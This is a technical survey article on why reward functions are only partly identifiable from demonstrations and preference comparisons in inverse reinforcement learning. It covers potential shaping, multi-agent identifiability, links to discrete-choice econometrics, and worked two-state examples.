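# Partial identifiability of reward functions in reward learning and inverse reinforcement learning

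## What does it mean for a reward function to be only partly identifiable?

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what someone wants from what they do or say. They produce a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each thing that can happen in some environment, and a computer can then search for behaviour with a high total. Engineers use these methods because a good reward function, such as one for scoring a robot's scrambled eggs, is often hard to write by hand. But several quite different reward functions may fit the evidence equally well, and if that stays true however much evidence is collected, the reward function is only partially identifiable. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain informally that a person can have more than one reason for doing something, so the same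 behaviour can have more than one explanation.

### Rewards, policies and values

Researchers usually state the problem in a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities for the next state s' after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a, s') and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on, and the return of that trajectory is its total discounted reward:

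G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of what it would count for now.

The value V(s) of a policy is its expected return from state s. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, so that

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γV(s')],

where the expectation runs over the possible next states. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Its value and Q-function carry a star, V\* and Q\*, and in every state it takes an action with the largest Q\*.

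Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule for how a person's reward produces their behaviour. The simplest such rule is that the person always acts optimally. In learning from preferences, a person instead looks at two stretches of behaviour and says which is better, and the algorithm fits a reward function whose returns account for the answers.

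### Why more data does not help

Partial identifiability remains even with unlimited data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, separate it from a shortage of data by dividing the observer's task into two parts. The first part is statistical. The observer counts how often the person takes each action in each state, and if every state keeps coming up, those frequencies converge to the person's true policy. The observer can estimate the transition probabilities in the same way. The second part is to find the reward from the exact policy and transition probabilities. Further observation does not help with this part, because a whole set of reward functions, called the feasible set, produces the same policy.

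Real data sets are finite, so sampling error adds further uncertainty. Most results in this field describe the limit of infinite data, so they set an upper bound on what any algorithm can learn from a given kind of evidence.

### A two-state example

An example world has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move". Both actions always work, and γ = 0.9. The person's true reward is 1 for staying in B and 0 for anything else. The table compares this reward with a second, "shaped" reward.

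| State and action | Next state | True reward | Shaped reward | Q\* under true reward | Q\* under shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | A | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| A, move | B | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B, stay | B | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B, move | A | 0 | −10 | 8.1 | −1.9 |

Under the true reward, staying in B forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Moving from A to B earns nothing immediately and delays that return by one step, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Staying in A for one step before moving adds another step of delay, which lowers the value to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Moving from B to A and then back is also worth 8.1.

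Under the shaped reward, moving from A to B gives a reward of 9. The best plan is then to stay in B, which gives 0 per step, so B has value 0. Leaving B gives −10, and moving back adds only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, for a total of −1.9.

Under both rewards, the best actions are to move in A and stay in B. But read as descriptions of a person, the true reward describes someone who enjoys being in B, whereas the shaped one describes someone who enjoys only the moment of arriving, feels nothing while there and dreads leaving.

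Occasional mistakes by the person wouldn't help distinguish the two rewards either. Under both rewards, the better action's Q-value is higher by 0.9 in state A and by 1.9 in state B. In some common behavioural models, people choose better actions more often, with probabilities that depend exponentially on Q-values. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that only the differences between actions in the same state matter in such models, so the person would make the same mistakes equally often under both rewards.

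### Potential shaping and S'-redistribution

The shaped reward in the table comes from a general recipe, potential shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state (set to zero at states where the task ends) and let

R₂(s, a, s') = R₁(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Here Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. The new reward for staying in B, for example, is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0.

This leaves behaviour unchanged because it shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount. Along a trajectory, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the next adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, so everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The return of every trajectory that starts in s therefore falls by Φ(s), whatever the person does along the way. In the table, both Q-values in B fall by 10 and those in A do not change.

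Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced potential shaping as a way to add bonus rewards that speed up learning without changing which policies are optimal. Without it, a bonus can teach the wrong behaviour. One program that was learning to ride a bicycle got a bonus for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly. Potential shaping removes this incentive because a round trip earns no extra reward. In the example, going from A to B adds 9, and coming back a step later subtracts 0.9 × 10 = 9. Ng and colleagues proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies of every MDP, and that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to do this if the designer knows nothing about the MDP. In one known environment, other changes can also preserve the optimal policy, such as doubling every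 reward.

A different change matters when rewards can depend on where an action leads. S'-redistribution alters the rewards for an action's possible next states while keeping their expected value the same:

E[R₁(s, a, s')] = E[R₂(s, a, s')] for every s and a.

Suppose "move" took the person from A to B only half the time. One reward function could give 0 whatever happens, and another could give 5 for arriving and −5 for failing. Both average 0, so they produce the same Q-function and the same behaviour. The definition also puts no limit on the reward for transitions that never happen. In the original example, staying in A never leads to B, so R(A, stay, B) could be a million without affecting the Q-function or behaviour, unless the environment later changed.

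Researchers disagree about whether to account for this second kind of ambiguity. Cao and colleagues use rewards of the form R(s, a), for which S'-redistribution does not arise. They note that this loses no generality in a fixed MDP, because one can always replace R(s, a, s') with its average over next states. Skalse and Abate keep the dependence on s' and say that it reveals structure that the simpler form hides. Both are right about a fixed environment. But the average depends on the current transition probabilities, so anyone who plans to use the reward under different ones should want to know what information the averaging removed.

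### Matching evidence to uses

A feasible set can contain many reward functions without causing a problem if they all lead to the same result. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a framework for comparing any kind of evidence with any intended use.

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would generate in the infinite limit. For IRL, f(R) might be the optimal policy for R. For preference learning, it might be the ranking of all trajectories by their return or, if people answer with some noise, the probability of each answer. If R\* is the true reward, the learner receives f(R\*) and should return some R' with f(R') = f(R\*). The function f thus sorts all reward functions into groups, with R₁ and R₂ in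 the same group exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂). They call this sorting the invariance partition of f. They also describe the groups by the changes that keep a reward inside its group. For instance, f determines R "up to potential shaping" when f(R₁) = f(R₂) if and only if R₁ and R₂ differ by potential shaping.

The intended use is a function too. Let g(R) be whatever someone wants to compute from the learned reward, such as an optimal policy. Learning R' in place of R\* does no harm as long as g(R') = g(R\*). So the use g tolerates the ambiguity of the source f when

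f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all R₁ and R₂.

Skalse and colleagues write this as f ≤ g and read it as "f is no more ambiguous than g".

In the two-state world, let f be the optimal policy. The true and the shaped reward then fall in the same group, and either will do for making a robot act well in that world. But suppose a planner wants to know in which state the person is better off. Under the true reward, B is worth 10 and A is worth 9. Under the shaped reward, B is worth 0 and A is worth 9, so a planner using it would put the person in A, the wrong state, even with flawless data and an unchanged environment. Skalse and Abate make a similar distinction between using IRL to imitate someone, where the inferred preferences need not be the real ones, and using it to find out what the person wants, where they must be.

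If a use fails this condition, a learner isn't guaranteed to pick a good reward function from the group. It may still happen to pick one, but the choice then depends on the algorithm's inductive bias rather than the data.

Ambiguity never shrinks as one computes further from the reward. Suppose g can be computed from f, so that g(R) = h(f(R)) for some function h. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then applying h to both sides gives g(R₁) = g(R₂). Rewards in the same group under f are therefore in the same group under g, and g may also merge groups that f keeps separate. For example, Q\* is computed from the reward, and the optimal policy is computed from Q\*. Q\* depends on the reward only through its average over next states, so S'-redistribution changes neither Q\* nor anything derived from it, including the optimal policy. Potential shaping does change Q\*, since the Q-value of staying in B is 10 under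 one reward and 0 under the other. But it doesn't change the optimal policy, which depends only on which action is best in each state.

If a source of evidence is too coarse to distinguish two reward functions, no amount of processing will distinguish them. Ambiguity in f does not affect anything that can be computed from f, because the result is the same for every reward function consistent with f.

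Some pairs of data sources are incomparable, meaning that each distinguishes rewards that the other does not. Using both leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone, because two rewards remain indistinguishable only if neither source distinguishes them. Skalse and colleagues expect little benefit from combining sources within a single environment, where most sources leave similar ambiguity about the reward. They see more promise in combining data from several environments.

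### Earlier work in control theory and economics

Control theorists and economists studied this question before machine learning researchers did. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone who observes an optimal controller can recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost it minimises. Economists took up related problems in the 1970s, as Cao and colleagues recount, and Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic forecasting gave them a reason to care which of the rewards that fit observed behaviour was the real one. Lucas argued that people change their decision rules when their circumstances change, so a rule that merely fits past behaviour is a poor guide to how they will respond to a new policy.

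Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the problem to machine learning, and Cao and colleagues credit that paper with observing that the problem is ill-posed. Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. One of them is always the reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good and so fits any behaviour. Another trivial solution gives the person 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else. Ng and Russell picked the reward that best separates the observed policy from its rivals. This produces a single sensible-looking answer, but the preference for wide margins comes from the algorithm, and the observed behaviour fits the other rewards in the set equally well.

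Econometricians had met the same obstacle in dynamic discrete choice, which infers preferences from repeated decisions such as when to replace a bus engine. Their models assume that a person maximises reward plus a random shock to each action, which the person sees and the researcher does not. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that when the shocks are Gumbel-distributed and suitably scaled, this model is equivalent to entropy-regularised IRL, where the person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The two give identical choice probabilities, so behaviour alone cannot show which model is true. The negative results also carry over, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces them through Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Choice probabilities determine the differences between Q-values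 in a state but not their level, and they identify the reward only up to potential shaping, averaged over next states.

Economists usually fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, which leaves exactly one reward function that fits the data. Kang calls this a normalisation and not a restriction, since it rules out no pattern of choices, but Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". In the two-state example, suppose that the person chooses with random shocks of the standard kind. A researcher who knows the choice probabilities and sets the reward for "move" to 0 in both states recovers the true reward. A colleague with the same data who sets "stay" to 0 instead gets the shaped reward, which is 9 for entering B and −10 for leaving it. Both reward functions fit every choice probability perfectly, but they disagree about whether the person is better off in A or in B. Kang's description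 therefore holds as long as the only aim is to reproduce behaviour in the world that produced the data, but the answer to a question about welfare depends on which action is the anchor.

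## What do demonstrations reveal about the reward?

A person who demonstrates a task perfectly reveals less about their reward function than one who makes mistakes, as long as the observer knows how the mistakes depend on the reward.

### A demonstrator who never errs

Optimal behaviour shows which actions are best in each state, but not how much better they are. Skalse and colleagues work out exactly what this leaves open for a demonstrator who takes every optimal action at least some of the time. A reward function R₂ fits the behaviour if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

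E[R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a,

with equality for the demonstrator's actions and strict inequality for all others. Ψ is then the optimal value function under R₂, so the condition means that the demonstrator's actions achieve the best possible value and every other action falls short of it.

In the two-state world, where the demonstrator moves from A to B and stays there, we can build a reward that fits by choosing any values for Ψ(A) and Ψ(B) and any positive shortfalls for the two wrong actions. These four choices determine all four rewards. The true reward corresponds to Ψ(A) = 9 and Ψ(B) = 10, with shortfalls of 0.9 for staying in A and 1.9 for leaving B. The demonstrator would behave identically if the 1.9 were 0.001 or a million, even though they would barely mind leaving B in the first case and would do almost anything to avoid it in the second.

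The assumption that the demonstrator sometimes takes each optimal action rules out the all-zero reward, because every action is optimal under that reward and this demonstrator would sometimes take all of them. Without this assumption, the all-zero reward remains possible, since the demonstrator might always break ties the same way.

An observer who sees only trajectories learns still less, because an optimal demonstrator may never enter some states. The rewards in those states can be almost anything, as long as the rewards for entering them are low enough to keep the demonstrator out.

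### Why mistakes are informative

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ\*(s, a)). The number β, called the inverse temperature, sets how reliably they pick the better action. For any two actions a and a' in the same state,

log π(a|s) − log π(a'|s) = β[Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, a')].

With β = 1, the person in the two-state world moves from A 71% of the time and stays in B 87% of the time. An observer who knows β can recover the gaps of 0.9 and 1.9 from those frequencies. Doubling every reward would double the gaps and make mistakes rarer, so the observer can rule out the doubled rewards, even though a perfect demonstrator would behave the same way under both. If β is unknown, the observer can't determine the scale of the reward, because doubling the rewards and halving β gives the same policy.

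As in discrete choice, the frequencies do not determine the level of the Q-values. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised policy determines the reward only up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution. Trajectories from either kind of demonstrator determine the reward almost as well as the policy itself, because these demonstrators eventually try every action. They add ambiguity only about the rewards of transitions that are unreachable from the starting states.

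These inferences depend on the assumed formula for mistakes. If someone erred out of habit or ignorance instead, the observer would still convert the frequencies of their choices into gaps in value, but those gaps would be meaningless.

### Every reward that fits a noisy demonstrator

Cao and colleagues give an explicit formula for the whole feasible set when the demonstrator is entropy-regularised. Such a person maximises the discounted sum of f(s, a) + λH, where f is the reward, H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of their choice in the current state, and λ (equal to 1/β) sets how much they value randomness. Write V for the best achievable value, including the entropy bonus, and Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γE[V(s')]. The standard solution of this problem is

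V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ) and π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

Taking logarithms in the second equation and substituting for Q gives

λ log π(a|s) = f(s, a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s),

and rearranging gives the reward:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s')] + v(s), with v = V.

So every reward that fits the policy has this form. The surprising half of the theorem is the converse, that v can be any function of the state. To see why, suppose we choose any v and define f by the formula. Then f(s, a) + γE[v(s')] equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Substituting this into the equation for V gives λ log Σₐ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. The chosen v therefore solves the equation for the value function. When γ is below 1, that equation has only one solution, so v is the value function for f, and the resulting policy is π.

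Changing v changes f by potential shaping, averaged over next states.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 5 actions, the reward function has 50 values. The policy gives 5 probabilities in each state, but they must sum to 1, so only 4 are independent, for a total of 40. The remaining 10 unknowns are the values of v, one for each state.

The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward λ log π(a|s). This describes a person who gains nothing from planning ahead and whose liking for each action can be read directly from how often they choose it. Another choice of v describes someone who puts up with unpleasant actions because of the states they lead to. Observing one person in one environment cannot distinguish these two descriptions, because the person's actions depend on both the immediate reward and the value of the next state.

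### Adding a second agent

Someone who cares less about the future, or whose actions have different consequences, mixes these two things in different proportions. Cao and colleagues show that a second such agent can remove nearly all the ambiguity. Suppose both agents have the same reward and the same λ, and mark the second agent's policy, discount factor, transitions and value function with a tilde. The formula for f holds for each of them, so the two expressions must be equal:

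λ log(π(a|s)/π̃(a|s)) = γE[v(s')] − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s')] − v(s) + ṽ(s).

(The second expectation in the preprint has v where it should have ṽ.) The observer knows the left side, and the right side is linear in the unknown values, so 10 states and 5 actions give 50 linear equations in 20 unknowns.

Cao and colleagues call the pair of problems "value-distinguishing" if, for any functions w and w̃ of the state, the equations

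w(s) − γE[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s')] for every s and a

force at least one of w and w̃ to be constant. Two solutions for v can then differ only by a constant, so the observer learns the reward up to an added constant. No amount of behaviour could reveal that constant, since adding the same number to every reward changes nobody's choices.

The condition is easy to check in the two-state world for agents with discount factors 0.9 and 0.5. Let Δ be the value in B minus the value in A. Comparing the equations for "stay" in the two states gives 0.1Δw = 0.5Δw̃. Comparing "stay" with "move" in A gives 0.9Δw = 0.5Δw̃. Both equations can hold only if Δw = 0, so w is constant and the pair is value-distinguishing.

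The table gives the behaviour of entropy-regularised agents with λ = 1 under the true reward and under the shaped one.

| Agent | Reward | Moves when in A | Stays when in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | True | 67% | 84% |
| γ = 0.9 | Shaped | 67% | 84% |
| γ = 0.5 | True | 59% | 79% |
| γ = 0.5 | Shaped | 99% | 99.6% |

The agent with γ = 0.9 behaves the same way under both rewards, but the agent with γ = 0.5 does not. The shaped reward adds a bonus for entering B and a penalty for leaving it, and these cancel only when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.5, the later penalty is discounted too heavily to offset the bonus. If this agent moves from A only 59% of the time, the shaped reward can be ruled out.

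Demonstrations from a perfect agent with γ = 0.5 would not distinguish the two rewards, because the best actions under both are to move in A and stay in B. The evidence against the shaped reward therefore comes entirely from how often the noisy agent errs. Cao and colleagues point out that Amin and Singh had earlier identified state-only rewards from agents without entropy regularisation, but only up to scale and a constant, and with suitably chosen environments.

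An observer must also estimate the policies, and if the two agents are too similar, small errors in those estimates can cause large errors in the inferred reward. In the two-state world, solving for v(B) − v(A) from these comparisons requires dividing by the difference between the discount factors. An error in an estimated log-probability can therefore be multiplied by 2.5 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 100 when they are 0.9 and 0.89. Cao and colleagues measure this sensitivity by the ratio of the largest to the second-smallest singular value of the equations' matrix, because the undetermined constant makes the smallest always zero. When the ratio is large, the reward is identifiable in theory but hard to estimate from real data.

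### The simulation

Cao and colleagues tested the theory on a randomly generated problem with 10 states, 5 actions and λ = 1. They gave their algorithm the exact transition probabilities and the exact policy for γ = 0.95, then searched from six random starting points for a reward and a value function that reproduced the policy.

The learned policies matched the true one closely, with differences on a scale of 10⁻⁴, but the learned rewards were wrong. Cao and colleagues then added the exact policy of an agent with γ = 0.25 and repeated the search. The algorithm now consistently found the true reward up to a constant. The remaining errors in the reward were on a scale of 10⁻¹, which they describe as an order of magnitude smaller than with one discount factor and attribute to the optimiser. The policies matched less closely than before, with differences on a scale of 10⁻³, so the better reward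 did not come from a closer fit to behaviour.

This is a clean demonstration of identifiability, but an easy case for estimation. The policies were exact and the discount factors were far apart.

Cao and colleagues did not check whether their simulated pair was value-distinguishing. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an equivalent test that a computer can run. The test puts the coefficients of the equations in a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and two columns for each state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank is one less than its number of columns. In their 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. Because tiny errors can change the rank, they also give a version for estimated transitions,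 which requires the second-smallest singular value to exceed a bound that grows with the estimation error.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

It may be hard to find two people with the same reward and known, different discount factors. Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the current state and not on the action. The action then matters only through where it leads, and the formula for f gives

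λ[log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)] = γ(E[v(s')|s, a] − E[v(s')|s, a₀])

for every action a and some fixed comparison action a₀. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward fits the policy if and only if some v solves these equations. There are usually more equations than unknowns, so behaviour can contradict the assumption. It does so in the two-state world. Under a state-only reward, going to B would be equally attractive from either state, but the agent with γ = 0.9 goes there 67% of the time from A and 84% of the time from B.

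If a state-only reward exists, one policy identifies it up to a constant exactly when, for every non-constant function v of the state, there is some state where the person's choice of action changes the expected value of v at the next state. When transitions are deterministic, this can be checked by linking two states whenever some state offers a choice between them. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if chains of these links connect all the states. This condition fails if daytime states lead only to night-time states and night-time states lead only to daytime states. Adding c to all daytime rewards and subtracting c/γ from all night-time rewards then changes no decision, so the observer cannot tell whether the person prefers days or nights.

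Rolland and colleagues noticed that this same condition on the environment makes a general reward identifiable from two agents that share the environment and differ only in their discount factors. Assuming a state-only reward can therefore replace observing a second agent, but the assumption may be false.

### More agents, deadlines and simpler rewards

Rolland and colleagues extend their test to any number of agents, and suggest that one person could serve as several agents by adapting to a changing environment while their reward stays fixed. But if part of the state, like the weather, evolves independently of everything else, no number of agents is enough to identify the full reward. A person may love sunshine, but if they can't affect the weather, adding a bonus for sunny days to their reward wouldn't change their decisions in any environment.

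Knowing the reward's features can solve this problem. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies outside its control. With 400 states and two environments, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. They then assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, remaining capital and investment. This made the reward exactly identifiable, including the constant, because no combination of the three features gives the same number everywhere. The method requires the researcher to know the right features in advance.

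Observing one agent with a deadline can also replace observing a second agent, because an agent with three steps left plans differently from one with thirty. Cao and colleagues show that the changing policy identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same at every step and the observer knows the reward at the end. The agent must also be able to reach every state at a common time, and different sequences of actions must lead it to divide its time among the states in sufficiently different ways.

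If the reward can change at every step, the ambiguity returns and is larger. On a grid of 25 cells over 50 steps, v has 1,250 free values. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) narrows the set of possible rewards by looking for the simplest explanation of the policy. One method assumes that the reward changes as few times as possible. It works backwards from the last step, keeping one reward for as long as it can explain the policy before starting a new one. The other method assumes that a small number of unknown features generate the rewards at all steps, which makes the table of rewards over time a low-rank matrix.

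On such a grid, with rewards that switched five times, the first method found all five switches when given the exact policy. It also found all five from 8 million trajectories, but averaged 3.5 from 1 million and only 1.1 from 200,000. With little data, a preference for simplicity made the person's goals look more stable than they were.

### People who discount differently

All the results so far assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward by the same factor. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Under hyperbolic discounting, a person's preference between two rewards can reverse as the rewards get closer. If a reward t days away has weight 1/(1 + t), for example, someone prefers 15 in eleven days to 10 in ten days, but ten days later prefers 10 today to 15 tomorrow.

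Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, characterise the feasible set for these agents. They find that IRL generally cannot infer enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. This is much worse than for exponential discounters, where the remaining ambiguity does not affect the optimal policies in the original environment. Assuming exponential discounting does not solve the problem, because the resulting feasible set is derived for a different kind of agent.

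### Larger state spaces and statistical inference

Most of these theorems cover finite lists of states and actions, and treat the policy as known. Two recent papers relax both restrictions.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* allows general state spaces with finitely many actions. It starts from the reward obtained by setting v = 0, which is the logarithm of the policy. Every other reward that fits differs from this one by shaping. Shaping changes the value of all policies by the same amount when they start from the same distribution of states, so a researcher can estimate how much better one policy is than another without choosing among the rewards, as long as the transitions and discount factor stay the same. To single out one reward, the researcher must fix its average in each state under some reference policy; fixing an anchor action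 is a special case. The paper also provides estimators with valid large-sample confidence intervals, which require a known discount factor, the same softmax choice rule, and a positive lower bound on the probability of every action.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) allows continuous states and actions over a finite horizon. Its estimation results assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that any change in the weights would change the demonstrator's behaviour. The squared error in the estimated weights then falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so a hundred times as many demonstrations cut the typical error by a factor of ten. The paper measures this error by its effect on behaviour, so a large mistake in a weight that barely influences the demonstrator's choices adds little to it. If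 some change in the weights would not affect behaviour, the analysis still applies to the combinations of weights that behaviour reveals.

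## What do preference comparisons reveal about the reward?

Because a demonstrator only chooses among the actions available in their current state, demonstrations leave open which of two states they would rather be in. Comparisons between two pieces of behaviour can reveal this. How much more they reveal than demonstrations depends on what people compare and how they make mistakes.

### From choices to differences in return

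Preference-learning algorithms usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which applies the formula for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator to pairs of trajectories instead of actions. If two trajectories have returns G₁ and G₂, a person prefers the first with probability

P = exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)).

Dividing P by 1 − P and taking logarithms gives

G₁ − G₂ = (1/β) log(P/(1 − P)).

Suppose β = 1. If the person prefers the first trajectory 73% of the time and the second 27%, the first trajectory's return is higher by log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. A split of 88% to 12% means a difference of about 2. As with demonstrations, an unknown β leaves the reward's scale undetermined.

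### What each kind of comparison determines

Skalse and colleagues work out how much unlimited data of several kinds can reveal about the reward function. They distinguish whole trajectories, which begin in one of the environment's starting states and go on forever, from fragments, which can begin anywhere and have any finite length. In the table, "noisy" means that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known β, and a lottery is a gamble over trajectories.

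| Evidence | Changes to the reward that the evidence cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state |
| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | The same shaping, and multiplying every reward by a positive number |
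| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the changes in the row above, and more in some environments |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | None |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Multiplying every reward by a positive number and, in some environments, any change that keeps the rewards in order and zero at zero |

Whole trajectories also reveal nothing about transitions that are unreachable from the starting states, and fragments reveal nothing about impossible transitions.

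The first two rows hold because potential shaping lowers a trajectory's return by the value of Φ at its starting state. Exact returns reveal any such shift, but comparisons reveal it only if it differs between starting states, because equal shifts cancel.

In the two-state world, the shaped reward uses Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. If every trajectory starts in A, its return is the same under both rewards, so even exact returns can't distinguish them. If some trajectories start in B, a single pair of trajectories is enough to distinguish the rewards. Under the true reward, starting in B and staying there is worth 10, while starting in A and moving to B is worth 9, so a person with β = 1 prefers the first trajectory 73% of the time. Under the shaped reward, the two are worth 0 and 9, and the person almost always prefers the second. By asking for this comparison repeatedly, a planner could learn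 where to put the person, which it could not learn from any amount of their behaviour.

Comparisons also distinguish rewards that differ by S'-redistribution among reachable transitions, because people see where each action led. In the earlier example, someone whose reward is 5 for a successful move and −5 for a failed one would prefer the successful move, while someone whose reward is 0 for both would be indifferent.

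### Why noise can help

Suppose a safe action leads to a middling outcome, a risky action leads to the best or the worst outcome with equal probability, and the task then ends. The outcomes might be worth 0, 1 and 3, or 0, 2 and 3. A person who never errs ranks them the same way in both cases. But the risky action is worth 1.5 on average, so it is better than the safe action in the first case and worse in the second. An agent therefore couldn't work out which action to take from noiseless comparisons of these outcomes, even with an unlimited number of them.

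Noisy comparisons would distinguish the two cases. With β = 1, the person prefers the best outcome to the middling one 88% of the time in the first case and 73% of the time in the second. A choice between the gamble and the middling outcome would also distinguish them, even if the person never errs. This is why preferences over lotteries determine the returns up to scale and an additive constant.

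If people gave the wrong answer 10% of the time regardless of how much the outcomes differed in reward, their answers would reveal only the order of the outcomes. The noise would not help identify the size of the differences.

A later paper, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), proves that noiseless comparisons determine the reward up to scale and potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, provided that γ is at least 0.5 and people compare all conceivable trajectories. This seems to contradict the example, but the conceivable trajectories include ones that the environment makes impossible, such as those in which the three outcomes repeat.

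These extra trajectories can serve the same purpose as gambles. With γ = 0.9, getting the middling outcome at every step is worth 10 in total if each occurrence is worth 1, and 20 if each is worth 2. Getting the best outcome for five steps and the worst one ever after is worth about 12.3. A person who never errs therefore prefers this mixed sequence if the middling outcome is worth 1, but prefers the constant middling sequence if it is worth 2. When γ is at least 0.5, all later steps together carry at least as much weight as the current one, so sequences of best and worst outcomes can match any value between that of always getting the worst outcome and that of always getting the best.

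The two results therefore concern different evidence. In the original environment, the task ends after one outcome, so these sequences could never occur and people would have to judge them from descriptions. Skalse and Abate give a tree-shaped environment in which comparing only the possible trajectories is not enough.

### Clips of equal length

The strongest result in the table, for noisy comparisons of fragments, also relies on an unusual question. Skalse and colleagues recover the reward for a transition by comparing it with an empty fragment, which has one state, no actions and a return of 0, so the difference between the two returns is the reward itself. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) similarly gives the empty history a value of 0 in a theorem about lotteries over finite histories. Preferences that satisfy the theorem's axioms determine the reward up to a positive scale.

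Real data sets usually contain pairs of clips of equal length and rarely compare a clip with an empty one. Suppose an agent in a maze receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the exit. Two three-step clips that don't reach the exit both total −3, and if the reward were +1 per step, both would total 3. People who judge clips by their totals are indifferent in either case, so their answers can't distinguish −1 per step from +1 per step. Yet the first reward makes an agent hurry to the exit, and the second makes it avoid the exit for as long as possible.

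Adding a constant to every reward is harmless in a task that never ends, because it is potential shaping with a constant Φ. But Φ must be 0 where a task ends, so in the maze adding a constant is not potential shaping, and it adds more to the return of longer episodes than shorter ones.

Including pairs in which one clip ends early fixes this. A clip that reaches the exit after one step totals −1 under the first reward, while a clip that keeps going totals −3. Under the second reward the totals are 1 and 3, so the preference reverses.

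Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, list three situations in which preferences based on each clip's total reward may not reveal the best policy: episodes vary in length, the preferences contain no noise, or each clip has only one transition. Single-transition clips contain no information about how much a person discounts the future.

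### Judging outcomes or decisions

Knox and colleagues also doubt that people judge a clip by its total reward, which they call its partial return. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because it contains no collision, but most people would probably prefer the second.

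They propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, the sum over its steps of

V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a).

Regret measures how far each action falls short of the best one available. Suppose one clip shows a person walking towards the exit of a maze and another shows them wandering away from it. If each step costs 1, the first clip has no regret and the second does. If each step earns 1 and the person discounts the future, neither clip has any regret unless it reaches the exit. Comparing clips of equal length can therefore distinguish the two rewards. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy preferences based on regret identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one.

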